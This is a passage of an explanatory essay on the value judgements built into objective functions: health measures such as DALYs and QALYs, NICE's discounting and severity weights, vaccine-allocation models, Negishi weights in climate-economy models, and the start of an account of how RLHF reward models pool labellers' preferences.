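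The rating also depends on whom researchers ask. People often adapt to a condition and later rate it as less bad than they first did. In *Value choices in summary measures of population health*, Schroeder compares two cases. A newly blind woman learns to do most things without help and decides that blindness hardly affects her life. An ambitious violinist loses some hearing and settles for a seat in a regional orchestra. It seems right to use the blind woman's later rating, but the violinist's lowered hopes are part of what she has lost. Researchers therefore can't use ratings made after adaptation without deciding which kinds of adaptation are good.

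Discounting has a similarly large effect. At 3% a year, a healthy year 30 years from now counts as about 0.41 of a year today ($1.03^{-30} \approx 0.41$). A vaccine that prevents the loss of 100 healthy years three decades from now therefore scores lower than a drug that adds 42 this year.

### Weights that came and went

The best-known study to use DALYs is the Global Burden of Disease, which estimates how much health the world loses to each disease and injury. Its first edition, for the year 1990, included both discounting and age weights. A year of healthy life at age $x$ had the weight

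$$0.1658\,x\,e^{-0.04x}$$

which rises from zero at birth to a peak at 25 and then slowly falls. A year at 25 counted as about 1.52, against 0.68 at age 5 and 0.71 at age 70. When the study reported that malaria had cost 28 million years of life, Schroeder points out, that was a weighted total and not a count of years.

Christopher Murray, who led the study, and his colleagues had moral reasons for these numbers. They argued that the well-being of some age groups is "instrumental in making society flourish", so society may care more about their health. Murray supported discounting because he worried that, without it, people alive today might have to make excessive sacrifices for future generations.

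*Quantifying the burden of disease due to premature mortality in Hong Kong* found that discounting at 3% cut the total years lost to early death by 25.5%, age weights cut it by 33.7%, and both together cut it by 51.6%. Age weights also changed which causes of death ranked near the top. But when *Environmental Burden of Disease in Europe* compared nine environmental risks with and without the two adjustments, their ranking stayed more or less the same. Anyone specifying an objective therefore needs to try such weights on the diseases in question to know whether their effect is negligible.

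The 2010 edition dropped both. *A scoping review of burden of disease studies estimating disability-adjusted life years*, which covers research on a tapeworm, calls this an attempt to simplify the results and notes that the original study had published figures with and without the weights. According to Schroeder, Murray's team gave a different reason, that DALYs should be "a strict summary measure of population health". Ease of calculation doesn't explain very well why the weights were added or why they were removed, since multiplying by an age weight takes a computer no noticeable time. Murray and his colleagues added them for moral reasons and removed them mainly because they had come to want a description of health, without a judgement about whose health mattered more.

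Schroeder thinks that equal weights in a measure are not in themselves a moral judgement, and that the judgement lies in how the measure is used. Someone hunting for an apartment can measure each one in square feet without believing that a square foot of closet is as valuable as a square foot of kitchen. They make that judgement only if they choose an apartment by its size alone. Likewise, a DALY total can describe lost health, and a ministry makes the value judgement when it funds whatever averts the most DALYs. The distinction is sound, but it only partly excuses people who publish a measure knowing that ministries will use it this way. The study's team acknowledged that its list of leading causes tends to influence priorities.

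Schroeder holds that a measure contains a value choice if its makers built it that way for value-based reasons. He imagines five economists who all discount a vaccine's benefits at 3%. Alice does so because each year there is a 3% chance that a cheap cure will arrive and make the vaccine unnecessary, so she clearly hasn't made a value choice. Ellen clearly has, because her reason is that we have stronger obligations to people alive now. David is harder to classify because he mindlessly copied the rate from a textbook, like the team that minimises squared error by default.

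Even on this narrow definition, Schroeder finds at least eight value choices in various editions of the study. Several have nothing to do with age or time:

- **Life expectancy.** A woman who dies at 40 in Kigali would probably have had fewer years left than a woman who dies at 40 in Paris. Murray gave both deaths the same number of lost years, because he thought it unfair for a death to count less in a poorer place.
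- **Two conditions at once.** Suppose somebody has two disabilities, each weighted 0.2. Multiplying what remains gives a combined weight of $1 - 0.8 \times 0.8 = 0.36$, while adding gives 0.4. Murray at first added, so that going blind would count as much for someone who was already disabled as for anyone else. The 2010 edition multiplied.
- **Grouping.** The 2010 list split cancers by site, and the highest, lung cancer, came 22nd. Grouped together, cancers would have come first.

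Lack of data does play a part in the second of these. Ideally researchers would survey people about blindness and deafness together, as well as about each separately, since the combination may be far worse than either formula implies. But there are too many combinations of conditions to survey them all. Adding and multiplying are about equally easy, though, so the need for a shortcut doesn't explain Murray's choice between them.

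### How Britain discounts future health

The Global Burden of Disease study has stopped discounting, but governments generally haven't. For many years the Green Book, the UK Treasury's guide to evaluating public spending, set a general rate of 3.5% a year and 1.5% for health. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), the body that decides which treatments the NHS in England should fund, has long used 3.5% as its standard rate for both costs and health.

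| Discount rate | Weight of a healthy year 30 years from now |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 |
| 1.5% | 0.64 |
| 3% | 0.41 |
| 3.5% | 0.36 |

Freeman and Groom (2026) explain in *Green Book Discount Rate Review* why the Treasury had two discount rates. Two percentage points of the 3.5% rate were there because the Treasury expected people to be richer in future, so an extra pound would benefit them less. It left those two points out for health because an extra year of health doesn't lose value as people get richer.

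Freeman and Groom, whom the Treasury had asked to review its discount rates, recommended a general rate of 3% and no separate rate for health. They accepted that the separate rate was "not strictly incorrect" but wrote that it "adds unnecessary complication" when officials compare projects across departments. Analysts would instead convert each year's health gains into money and discount the money like any other benefit. They could let the value of a healthy year grow by about 2% annually to reflect rising incomes.

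Under the old 3.5% rate, this would have made almost no difference, because growth of 2% cancels all but about 1.5 points of the discounting. Under the new rate, the same growth leaves only about one point, so a healthy year 30 years away counts as 0.75. If analysts forget to include the growth, or assume there is none, that year counts as 0.41. Freeman and Groom recommend further research on how fast the value of health rises with income.

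The government has lowered the general discount rate to 3% (University of York, 2026). In York Health Economics Consortium's *The Social Discount Rate Shift*, a November 2026 discussion among consultants, Hayden Holmes questions whether people discount health the way they discount money. Nobody can save or trade health, and many people would accept slightly worse health today for better health later. His colleague Stuart Mealing, who sits on a NICE committee for rare diseases, says he found that the discount rate affected every trade-off in committee meetings, though people outside economics often treat it as a dry constant in a spreadsheet.

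### Equal QALYs and the exceptions

There are good reasons to count every QALY equally. A common unit lets a health service compare a migraine drug with cataract surgery, and notice when it pays ten times as much for the same benefit in one clinic as in another. Counting QALYs equally also treats rich and poor patients alike, whereas valuing health by what patients would pay made Ana's extra year count five times as much as Cal's.

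Nadia's case shows a limit of this impartiality. The rule ignores who people are but counts how much health they can gain, and her disability reduces that. Weighting all QALYs equally may also conflict with a common belief that the sickest people have a stronger claim. The late health economist Alan Williams, whom Schroeder quotes, thought analysts should put such beliefs into numbers, because otherwise they remain appealing but vague slogans.

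Since 2022, NICE has multiplied the QALYs from treatments for severe conditions by up to 1.7. It normally recommends a treatment if the extra cost per QALY gained is below a threshold. In 2026, after a government decision, it raised the standard threshold range from £20,000–£30,000 to £25,000–£35,000. NICE would normally reject a drug that costs an extra £50,000 and adds 1.2 QALYs, because that is about £41,700 per QALY. With the highest multiplier, the drug adds 2.04 weighted QALYs at about £24,500 each, which is below the whole range, so NICE would normally recommend it.

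NICE measures severity by how many future QALYs patients lose to the condition under standard care, both in total and as a percentage of the QALYs they would otherwise expect. Under the 2022 rules, a loss of at least 12 QALYs or 85% qualifies for a multiplier of 1.2, and a loss of at least 18 QALYs or 95% qualifies for 1.7. Older patients who would expect fewer than 12 QALYs even without the condition can still qualify through the percentage.

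These losses are discounted, which works against young people with lifelong conditions. Suppose a condition lowers a 20-year-old's quality of life by 0.4 for the next 60 years. The full loss is 24 QALYs, enough for the highest multiplier. Discounted at 3.5%, it is about 10, too low for any multiplier. At 1.5% it would be nearly 16, enough for a multiplier of 1.2. Changing only the discount rate would therefore change which diseases count as severe.

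The size of the multiplier depends heavily on the budget. The severity modifier replaced an older one that gave about 1.7 times the weight to treatments that extended life for people close to death. NICE's *Questions from the public* (2025) explains that NICE wanted the change to cost the health service nothing overall. NICE tracks the average weight across decisions in its board papers, and has promised to investigate if it falls below 1.10 for two quarters in a row. Keeping the change cost-neutral is a sensible way to protect other patients, because money for a new drug usually comes from other care, but it can't show how much severity ought to matter. NICE has commissioned research on what the public thinks and held a public dialogue on the subject. Participants were surprised to learn that NICE doesn't know which patients lose out when the NHS pays for a new treatment. The dialogue's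 recommendations include exploring whether anything besides lost QALYs should affect severity.

Other weights are less visible. For treatments of very rare diseases, NICE uses a threshold of £100,000 to £300,000 per QALY. Its stated reason is that developing medicines and gathering evidence is difficult with so few patients. The higher threshold has the same effect as multiplying these patients' QALYs by roughly four to nine.

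Another fix, a measure called equal value of life-years gained, addresses Nadia's problem directly. The Institute for Clinical and Economic Review, an American research group that assesses drug prices, reports it alongside QALYs. It counts every added year of anyone's life at about 0.85, roughly the average quality of life in the general population. Ten added years therefore score 8.5 for both Nadia and Owen. The measure still counts improvements to the quality of years that patients would have lived anyway, as QALYs do, so a cure for Nadia's disability keeps its value.

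This repair counts added years equally whatever their quality. A drug that gives patients ten more years in constant pain scores the same as one that gives them ten more comfortable years, although patients would prefer the second. Publishing both measures shows a purchaser when they differ, but the purchaser still has to decide which to follow. In the US, the Affordable Care Act of 2010 settled part of the question by barring Medicare, the public insurance programme for older and disabled people, from using QALYs as a threshold for coverage.

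In distributional cost-effectiveness analysis, a more ambitious method, analysts estimate how many QALYs each social group would gain from a programme and how many it would lose because the programme's funding was diverted from other services. They can then weight the groups by how healthy they are. A common weight uses Acland's income formula with healthy life expectancy in place of income, so a higher $\varepsilon$ gives more weight to less healthy groups.

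Suppose one programme would bring 100 QALYs to the richest fifth of the population, who can expect 75 healthy years, and another would bring 80 to the poorest fifth, who can expect 60. If $\varepsilon$ is 0, every QALY counts equally and the first programme ranks higher. If it is 1, a QALY for the poorer group counts 1.25 times as much and the programmes tie. If it is 3, a QALY for the poorer group counts almost twice as much and the second programme ranks higher. To apply these weights, analysts need to know who uses each service and who suffers when it is cut back, which health systems often don't record. NICE says it can accept a higher price where a disease involves significant health inequalities, and gives the example of gene editing for sickle cell disease, which in Britain mainly affects Black people.

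Changes to the quality ratings can shift priorities even if nobody mentions weights. NICE's preferred questionnaire, the EQ-5D, asks patients about mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain and mood. The older version offers three answers to each question and the newer one five. In August, *NICE has updated how it values quality of life* (Lamb, 2026) reported that NICE had adopted the newer version, with new ratings from a survey of the public. Lamb writes for the drug industry's trade body, which fears that medicines that improve life without extending it will do worse. The industry has an interest in saying so, but the concern is plausible. If respondents to the new survey rated a poor state of health more favourably than before, curing it will gain fewer QALYs, while extending life in that state will gain more.

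### What an epidemic model counts

QALYs and DALYs require a lot of data, and epidemics move fast. Modellers who advise governments therefore tend to use simpler outcomes, such as infections, hospital stays, deaths or years of life lost. In *Ethical considerations in infectious disease modelling for public health policy*, Silva, Del Valle and Plank (2025) write that the choice of outcome depends on a model's purpose, the available data and practical considerations, and that it involves value judgements.

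Their example is closing schools, which almost every country did during the COVID-19 pandemic. Many models showed how closures slowed the virus, but they typically left out lost education, loneliness and the burden on parents. A model that counts only infections and deaths gives these harms zero weight, though governments could weigh them separately. All three harms often fell hardest on poor families and on children with disabilities, but closures also protected people whose immune systems made the virus especially dangerous to them.

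Even among health outcomes, the choice can change who comes first. Imagine a health service with 10,000 doses of vaccine and three groups that could have them:

| Who gets the doses | Infections prevented | Deaths prevented | Years of life saved per death prevented | Total years saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adults in their thirties | 3,000 | 3 | 50 | 150 |
| Adults in their sixties | 2,000 | 9 | 24 | 216 |
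| Adults in their eighties | 1,000 | 20 | 6 | 120 |

The youngest group comes first if the objective is to prevent infections, the oldest if it is to prevent deaths, and the middle group if it is to save years of life. The numbers are invented, but Bubar and colleagues (2021) found a similar split in *Model-informed COVID-19 vaccine prioritization strategies by age and serostatus*, which compared five ways of allocating scarce doses by age. With a vaccine that was very good at blocking transmission, starting with adults aged 20 to 49 minimised infections. Starting with people over 60 minimised deaths in most scenarios. It also usually minimised years of life lost, because older people's much higher risk of dying of COVID-19 outweighed their having fewer years left.

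A government that wanted to save lives would therefore have chosen much the same COVID-19 policy whether it counted deaths or life-years lost. But targeting infections just because they were easier to count would have been a serious mistake.

### The AstraZeneca decision in British Columbia

In spring 2021, officials in British Columbia, Canada, had to decide whether to keep offering the AstraZeneca vaccine to front-line workers. The vaccine protected against COVID-19 but in rare cases caused dangerous blood clots. Amin Adibi and colleagues built a model that compared the expected deaths if these workers got the vaccine immediately with the expected deaths if they had to wait for another one. They concluded that the benefits of continuing "far outweigh the risk" for society and for individuals over 40, or over 30 in high-risk areas.

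*Value judgments in a COVID-19 vaccination model* (Harvard, Winsberg and colleagues, 2021), which Adibi co-wrote, examines the choices behind that conclusion. The model included infections, hospital stays, deaths, long COVID and the clots. It left out costs and non-fatal side effects such as heavy menstrual bleeding. It distinguished people by age, sex and whether they were front-line workers, but not by race, income, neighbourhood or household size, so nobody could use it to ask whether the province should send vaccines first to crowded households or poor neighbourhoods.

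Modellers often leave out factors such as race because they have no good data on them. Harvard and colleagues reply that a lack of data doesn't by itself determine whether to leave them out. The team could have used poorer data, or data from elsewhere, or decided that a model without race would be too incomplete to publish. Each option has drawbacks, and choosing between them takes moral as well as scientific judgement. Speed mattered a lot in this case, because waiting for better data would have delayed vaccinations.

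Adibi's team ran the model with two estimates of the risk of dying from clots caused by the vaccine. European regulators estimated that the vaccine caused clots in one person in 153,000 and that 21% of those people died, which works out at 1.4 deaths per million vaccinations. A Canadian advisory committee put the figures at one in 100,000 and 40%, or 4 deaths per million. The team also tried three rates of spread, in which each infected person infected 1.15, 1.35 or 1.5 others. The actual figure in the north of the province was lower, between about 0.93 and 1.02. Harvard and colleagues think that somebody there who worked from home and saw few people could reasonably have decided to wait.

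An average that is accurate for an age group can be wrong for some of its members. Vaccinating everyone may save the most lives while slightly raising the risk for a few people. Harvard and colleagues suggest that modellers with utilitarian views might be less inclined to include details that would help those few identify themselves and decline vaccination. This is a hypothesis, and they offer no evidence that Adibi's team did so. Interviews with health economics modellers in the same province give the hypothesis some support, since several had left age and sex out of their models to prevent discrimination.

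Reporting only a model's net number of lives saved also implies that a death from the vaccine is exactly as bad as a death from the virus. Many people would disagree, because officials would have caused the first and only failed to prevent the second. Others would say the two are equally bad, since the cause makes no difference to the person who dies.

### Putting several values in one model

Zarebski, Tellioglu and colleagues (2025), in *Including frameworks of public health ethics in computational modelling of infectious disease*, built a model in which users can choose between these views. It simulates COVID-19 in a city like Melbourne, with 4,395,000 people under 70 and 605,000 aged 70 or over. The decision variables are the share of each group to vaccinate before the outbreak begins. The model then scores each plan by

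$$L = (1 - w_I - w_V)\,L_{\text{total}} + w_I\,L_{\text{infection}} + w_V\,L_{\text{vaccine}}$$

where a lower score is better. $L_{\text{total}}$ is the total number of days people spend in hospital, whether because of the virus or the vaccine. $L_{\text{infection}}$ measures how unequally the hospital days from infection fall on the two groups, relative to their size, and $L_{\text{vaccine}}$ does the same for side effects. The weights $w_I$ and $w_V$ show how much the user cares about each kind of equality.

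An infection causes about 30 times as many expected hospital days in an older person as in a younger one, but a vaccination causes three times as many in a younger person as in an older one, mostly because of a heart inflammation that affects young men.

With unlimited doses, the model vaccinates everyone, whether it minimises total hospital days or puts nearly all the weight on an equal burden of infection. It could make the groups more equal by leaving younger people unprotected, but vaccinating them also protects older people, who would otherwise catch the virus from them.

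The objectives lead to different plans when there are only a million doses. To minimise hospital days, the city vaccinates all 605,000 older people and gives the other 395,000 doses to younger people. With almost all the weight on an equal burden of infection, it vaccinates the older people and leaves the other doses unused, because protecting younger people would widen the gap between the groups. Philosophers call this levelling down, and it is a standard objection to valuing equality for its own sake. Zarebski and colleagues note that it may violate the principle of doing no harm. In their model, doses go unused only when $w_I$ is above 0.8, so a user who gives equality a more moderate weight gets the same plan as one who ignores it.

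Equalising side effects does more damage. Because the vaccine is three times as risky for the young, equal risk means vaccinating three times as large a share of the old. A million doses would then cover about 48% of older people and 16% of younger ones, leaving more than half of those in most danger from the virus unvaccinated. The model switches to this kind of plan once $w_V$ reaches about 0.5, which Zarebski and colleagues think few policymakers would choose.

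They don't expect these results to hold for every disease. In a model of COVID-19 in the United States, Stafford and colleagues also found that a plan could minimise both deaths and inequality if there was enough vaccine for more than 30% of the population. But for H1N1 flu, Goldstein and colleagues found it best to vaccinate children, who were at low risk but spread the virus to others. Vaccinating children first may reduce total illness while leaving the most vulnerable group without direct protection.

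Including these values took very little computing. With unlimited doses, Zarebski and colleagues tried every combination of the two shares in steps of 2%, about 2,600 plans. A full-scale epidemic model would take longer to run, and a model with two age groups can't show inequality by income or ethnicity. Still, it is hard to argue after this work that modellers count only total illness because including other values would be unworkable.

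The weights are harder to interpret. The three terms have very different ranges, so Zarebski and colleagues rescale each one to run from 0 to 1. By a rough calculation from their parameters, the greatest possible inequality in side effects is about 360 hospital days across the city, whereas an epidemic without vaccines would cause something like 50,000. After rescaling, a $w_V$ of 0.1 makes one day of inequality in side effects count more than ten times as much as an ordinary day in hospital. This probably helps explain why, with unlimited doses, the model changes its plan when $w_V$ is only about 0.1. An official who chose a weight just above that, meaning to give side effects a little consideration, would leave about 70% of people under 70 unvaccinated.

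## Weights that keep world incomes as they are: climate-economy models

Users of Zarebski and colleagues' epidemic model have to enter the weights themselves, so they at least know the weights exist. Many climate-economy models calculate the weights automatically, and give more weight to people's welfare the richer their region is.

Climate-economy models, also called integrated assessment models, combine a simple model of the economy with a simple model of the climate. Economic production causes emissions, which warm the planet and reduce later consumption. Cutting emissions costs money now but prevents some of that damage. The software searches for the path of cuts that maximises total welfare over several centuries. That path implies a carbon price, the charge per tonne of carbon dioxide that would lead firms to make those cuts. William Nordhaus and Zili Yang introduced RICE, one of the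 best-known models, in *A Regional Dynamic General-Equilibrium Model of Alternative Climate-Change Strategies* (1996). The 2010 version of RICE divides the world into 12 regions.

### Why an equal-weights model moves money to the poor

The objective in such a model looks like this:

$$W = \sum_t \beta^t \sum_i L_{it}\,\alpha_{it}\,u(c_{it})$$

Here $L_{it}$ is the population of region $i$ at time $t$, $c_{it}$ is consumption per person, $u$ converts consumption into welfare, $\beta^t$ discounts later welfare, and $\alpha_{it}$ is the weight on each person's welfare.

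The marginal utility of consumption is the welfare that one extra dollar adds, and it falls as people get richer. Many modellers set $u(c) = \ln c$, which makes marginal utility $1/c$. Suppose each person in a rich region consumes $60,000 a year, and each person in an equally populous poor region consumes $3,000. An extra dollar then adds 20 times as much welfare in the poor region. Moving $1,000 from a rich person to a poor one lowers the rich person's welfare by about 0.017 and raises the poor person's by about 0.29. If every $\alpha$ is 1 and nothing in the model prevents transfers, the best policy is to transfer money until everyone consumes $31,500.

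Modellers have generally treated this result as a nuisance. Stanton (2010), in *Negishi welfare weights in integrated assessment models*, quotes Keller and colleagues, who accepted that large flows of capital to poor regions "would greatly improve social welfare" but used weights to prevent them, because otherwise climate change would be "drowned by the vastly larger problem of underdevelopment".

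### How Negishi weights work

The weights take their name from the economist Takashi Negishi. Stanton describes how climate modellers calculate them:

1. Run the model with equal weights and with no trade or transfers between regions.
2. For each region and period, set the weight to the inverse of the marginal utility of consumption, $\alpha_{it} = 1/u'(c_{it})$.
3. Fix those weights and run the model again.

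The second run changes each region's consumption a little, so some modellers recalculate the weights and repeat the process until they stop changing.

In the logarithmic case, the inverse of marginal utility is consumption, so the weights are 60,000 for the rich region and 3,000 for the poor region, or 20 to 1. An extra dollar adds $60{,}000 \times 1/60{,}000 = 1$ to the objective in the rich region and $3{,}000 \times 1/3{,}000 = 1$ in the poor region, so moving money to the poor no longer raises the objective.

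The ratio depends on the welfare curve. In RICE, marginal utility falls faster, as $c^{-1.5}$, which would make the ratio in this example about 89 to 1. *Optimal Carbon Prices in an Unequal World* (Lang, 2025) ran RICE with Negishi weights and found that the welfare of someone in the United States in 2025 counted roughly 70 times as much as that of someone in Africa.

Within any one period, a Negishi-weighted model adds up dollars. Suppose a climate policy costs a rich person $100 and spares a poor person $50 of storm damage. The model counts this as a net loss of $50. With equal weights on welfare, the poor person's gain is ten times the rich person's loss. "Unweighted" cost–benefit analysis also counts this policy as a $50 loss, but without explicit weights. Climate modellers had to write down very unequal weights because their objective started from welfare instead of money.

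### Three reasons for the weights

The computational reason for using these weights comes from a theorem that Negishi proved in 1960. In a competitive market where everyone spends only what they have, the outcome maximises a weighted sum of people's welfare, with weights equal to the inverses of their marginal utilities. The theorem lets a modeller find a market equilibrium without searching directly for prices that balance every market at once. The modeller can instead solve a single planning problem, check whether each region stays within its budget, adjust the weights and solve it again.

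Modellers still work this way. *AD-MERGE 2.0* (Amirmoeini and colleagues, 2026) presents a model of energy, climate damage and adaptation that uses logarithmic welfare. After each solution, the software takes the prices of traded goods, uses them to value each region's consumption and trade, and updates the weights. It repeats this until the weights barely change. This is a sensible shortcut for simulating how markets would behave.

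RICE departs from Negishi's theorem, which gives each person one fixed weight. *Welfare-Maximizing Climate Policy and the Role of Climate Finance* (Lang, 2024) reports that Nordhaus and Yang found that fixed weights still produced unrealistically large flows between regions. They tried limiting each region's debts, which stopped the flows but left regions with different carbon prices. They then recalculated the weights for every period, which removed the flows and produced a single world price. A single price is attractive because it cuts emissions at the lowest total cost in dollars.

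Lang cites work by Anthoff, Dennig and Emmerling showing that time-varying weights distort how regions trade off present against future consumption, so the result isn't even efficient. *On Differentiated Carbon Prices and Discount Rates* adds that if countries discount the future at different rates, their efficient carbon prices must differ too. It argues that climate modellers avoided that conclusion because their weights altered each country's time preferences. The theorem is therefore a poor defence of the weights in RICE.

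The analytical reason is that a model may have no realistic way to represent flows of capital. Yang and Nordhaus, whom Stanton quotes, described a version of RICE whose only links between regions were small channels for sharing technology. With equal weights, capital from the richest region "inundates" those channels, and the model records huge gifts of money as technology transfer. It is reasonable to want to keep that artefact out of the results, but a modeller can do so by forbidding the flows. In the 2010 version of RICE, regions already can't send each other anything.

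The political reason for these weights, which is separate from tractability, is that rich countries won't agree to large transfers. That forecast is probably right, at least for transfers big enough to equalise incomes. The dispute is over whether it can justify a weight on welfare.

### Stanton, DeLong and the modellers' defence

Stanton thinks the forecast is a weak basis for the weights. Rich countries already give grants, technical help and debt relief, which are modest forms of redistribution. Modellers also aren't usually so strict about what is practical, since their models commonly call for emissions cuts that today's technology can't deliver.

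She also finds the models inconsistent, because they apply falling marginal utility between generations but not between people alive at the same time. They assume that people in the future will be richer, so an extra dollar will do less for them. With logarithmic welfare, a dollar for somebody twice as rich as people today counts half as much. That lowers the value of preventing future damage and so favours smaller emissions cuts now. Yet a dollar for an American who is 20 times as rich as someone in a poor region counts as much as a dollar for the poor person.

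Stanton seems most bothered that few users know about any of this. Technical descriptions tend to say that the weights equalise "the shadow price of capital", a phrase most officials would not understand. She writes that Negishi-weighted advice would be optimal only in a world where redistribution "cannot and will not take place".

In Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* (2016), the economist Brad DeLong replied that even this concedes too much, because a good policy weights its effects on each person's welfare equally whether or not anyone redistributes income. This seems right, and it answers the political reason. A rich country that will never send money to a poor one has fewer options, but it can still decide how much carbon to emit. Its refusal to send money is no reason to give less weight to the harm to people in the poor country.

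The modellers' main defence is that the weights were never meant as moral judgements. Lang quotes Nordhaus as saying that if the distribution of income is ethically unacceptable, the maximisation is "purely algorithmic". Amirmoeini and colleagues likewise write that their weights "are not imposed as normative equity weights". This is a complete defence for a study that predicts energy prices, but it works less well for one that reports an "optimal" carbon price, because a government that adopts the price is treating it as advice. Lang notes that drawing such advice from these models would require a moral justification for the weights, which the modellers have disclaimed.

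Another defence of Negishi weights is that climate policy should be efficient, and governments can deal with inequality separately through transfers. But the efficient amount of emissions cuts depends on how income is distributed, because people's willingness to pay for cuts varies with their income. The Negishi solution would therefore generally stop being efficient if the transfers took place, and without them it would still fail to maximise total welfare.

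Lang, Kotchen and Gordon (2026), in *Coase Meets Negishi*, offer a more interesting rationale, based on property rights. If countries have a right to pollute, those who benefit from emissions cuts should pay for them. If countries have a right to be free of pollution, the polluters should pay. Each rule implies its own weights and efficient outcome, and both involve payments between countries. So even someone who accepts today's incomes as given still has to decide who owns the atmosphere, and using Negishi weights amounts to choosing a mixture of the two rights.

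### Ruling out transfers directly

A modeller can give everyone's welfare equal weight and add a constraint that no money crosses borders. Lang did this in RICE and compared the results with those from Negishi weights. One version required a single global carbon price, and another let the price vary by region. Prices are in 2022 dollars per tonne of carbon dioxide.

| Objective | Carbon price in 2025 | Peak warming | Emissions, compared with Negishi weights |
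|---|---|---|---|
| Negishi weights | $25 | 3.00°C | – |
| Equal weights, one world price | $29 | 2.93°C | 5% lower |
| Equal weights, prices vary by region | $5 (Africa) to $338 (US) | 2.60°C | 21% lower |

Equal weights remove a 70-to-1 ratio, yet they make surprisingly little difference when there is a single carbon price. That price protects poor people from climate damage but also makes them pay for emissions cuts, and equal weights magnify both effects.

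Lang works out which effect is larger by asking what world carbon price each region would choose if it cared only about itself. Africa would choose $64, the EU $63, the US $30, India $29, China $13 and Russia $7. Under some simplifying assumptions, the Negishi price is the average of these preferred prices weighted by the size of each region's economy, which Lang calls "one dollar, one vote". The equal-weights price is approximately the average weighted by population, or "one person, one vote", so it is higher if poor regions want a higher price than rich ones.

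Equal weights don't always raise the carbon price. In Lang's simpler two-region model, they would lower it by about 17% if climate damage took half as large a share of income in the poor region as in the rich one. In RICE, the result depends almost entirely on Africa, which has the highest damage relative to its economy and the fastest-growing population. When Lang gave Africa the same relationship between temperature and damage as the US, peak warming with equal weights went back to 3.00°C. The reliability of the $29 figure therefore depends on how good the estimates of African damage are.

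Letting carbon prices vary by region has a larger effect. At the best prices, cutting the last tonne of emissions reduces welfare equally in every region, rather than costing the same number of dollars. An extra dollar adds about 70 times as much welfare in Africa as in the US, so the American price is about 70 times the African one. Emissions rise in the three poorest regions but fall by more elsewhere. Rich regions lose consumption at first, and every region gains after 2150.

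Such different prices would encourage companies to move factories to countries with low carbon prices. Lang suggests that charges on imports and binding limits on emissions could prevent this, though governments would have to agree on those too.

The weights on future people matter more than the weights on regions, at least with a single price. In the main results, Lang discounts future welfare by 1.5% a year. At 0.1%, the price rises from $25 to $100 with Negishi weights and from $29 to $121 with equal weights. This may be why economists have argued so much more about discounting than about regional weights.

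All these figures come from one model, which doesn't represent inequality within its 12 regions. Lang also simplified the model by fixing how much each region saves, because the optimisation was already slow. Still, Lang's results show that modellers can rule out transfers without giving rich people's welfare more weight. The transfers that Negishi weights were supposed to prevent don't appear, and the remaining differences in policy come from counting people equally.

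A total ban on transfers isn't realistic either. Rich countries have promised $100 billion a year in climate finance. In the 2024 paper, Lang found that spending this money on emissions cuts in developing countries would raise the equal-weights price for 2025 from $29 to $54, because poor regions would no longer bear so much of the cost. *Climate Change, Inequality and Optimal Climate Policy* (Bourany, 2025) similarly finds that the best carbon tax depends crucially on which means of redistribution are available. A modeller who writes the limit on transfers as a constraint can loosen it when governments promise money, which isn't possible with Negishi weights because they make any transfer look pointless.

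### Equity weights and results side by side

Equity weights count a dollar gained or lost in a poor region more than a dollar gained or lost in a rich one. They usually equal the marginal utility of consumption, the quantity that Negishi weights cancel out. Stanton names two models that can use equity weights, FUND and PAGE. PAGE calculates the consequences of policies instead of searching for the best one, so it can't equalise the world's incomes and doesn't need Negishi weights to prevent that.

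Analysts often use equity weights to estimate the social cost of carbon, the damage from one more tonne of emissions. The estimate then depends on which region's dollar counts as 1. Suppose a tonne does $1 of damage in each region, rich and poor, with logarithmic welfare as before. If the rich region's dollar counts as 1, the poor region's loss counts as $20 and the total is $21. If the poor region's dollar counts as 1, the rich region's loss counts as 5 cents and the total is $1.05. Both totals describe the same loss of welfare. An official who compares either one with the cost of a wind farm has to weight that cost on the same scale, or the comparison will be badly wrong.

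Stanton also suggests openly maximising money. This would at least be consistent, because it would drop falling marginal utility between generations as well as between regions. Modellers would then no longer discount future gains on the grounds that future people will be richer. Anyone who wanted equity weights could add them as a visible setting.

The easiest suggestion for modellers to follow is to publish results with and without Negishi weights, so that readers can see how much the advice depends on them. This takes extra model runs, but nobody has to settle the ethics first. In *Utilitarian benchmarks for emissions and pledges promote equity, climate and development*, Budolfson, Anthoff and colleagues needed only a simple change to a model to produce an equal-weights benchmark, and its results were very different from those of minimising costs. Modellers could also score each policy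 on several objectives, such as total welfare, the welfare of the poorest regions and years spent above a temperature limit. Somebody would still have to choose a policy, but they could see the trade-offs.

Modelers have only partly followed the suggestion since 2010. Lang lists RICE, MERGE, REMIND and WITCH among the popular models that use Negishi weights. In a technical supplement, Amirmoeini and colleagues explain their weights as a way to give an extra unit of income the same value in every region, but they don't add that this means giving more weight to the welfare of people in rich regions.

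### Adding up dollars in government

Ordinary cost–benefit analysis adds up what people would pay to get a policy's benefits or avoid its costs, and counts every dollar equally. The traditional justification is a test that the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed around 1940. A project passes if the winners could compensate the losers and still come out ahead. Amartya Sen, whom Stanton quotes, called such tests "either redundant or unconvincing". If the winners do pay, nobody is worse off and the test isn't needed. If they don't, it's unclear why the losers should regard the project as an improvement.

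Distributional weights are the usual remedy. The US guidance that allowed them, the 2023 revision of Circular A-4, lasted until 2025. Even generous domestic weights are mild by the standards of climate economics. Acland's limits of 5 and 0.2 would let a poor household's dollar count for at most 25 times as much as a rich household's. The ratio between Africa and the US in RICE is about 70.

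## One reward fitted to many people's preferences: training language models

A company that trains a chatbot never has to list the weight it gives each person, whereas climate modellers can publish the weight they give each region. The company shows people pairs of answers, asks which they prefer, fits one scoring function to all their choices, and trains the chatbot to score well. This works much as intended when people agree. When they disagree, the fitting procedure determines whose preference prevails. Yet Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang point out in *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) that the method was originally designed for a single user.

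### From pairs of answers to a trained model

The method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. It starts with a model that already writes fluent text:

1. People called labellers see a prompt with two possible answers and pick the better one. Some rank longer lists. In one OpenAI project they ranked four to nine answers per prompt, which gives between 6 and 36 pairs.
2. Engineers use these choices to fit a reward model, which reads a prompt and an answer and produces one number, the reward.
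3. They train the language model to write answers with high rewards, with a penalty for drifting too far from how it wrote before.

Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, explain that comparisons are appealing because people are much better at recognising a good answer than at describing one in general terms.

The reward model usually rests on the Bradley–Terry formula, which statisticians also use to rate chess players. If answers $a$ and $b$ have rewards $r_a$ and $r_b$, the chance that a labeller prefers $a$ is

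$$P(a \succ b) = \sigma(r_a - r_b), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}$$

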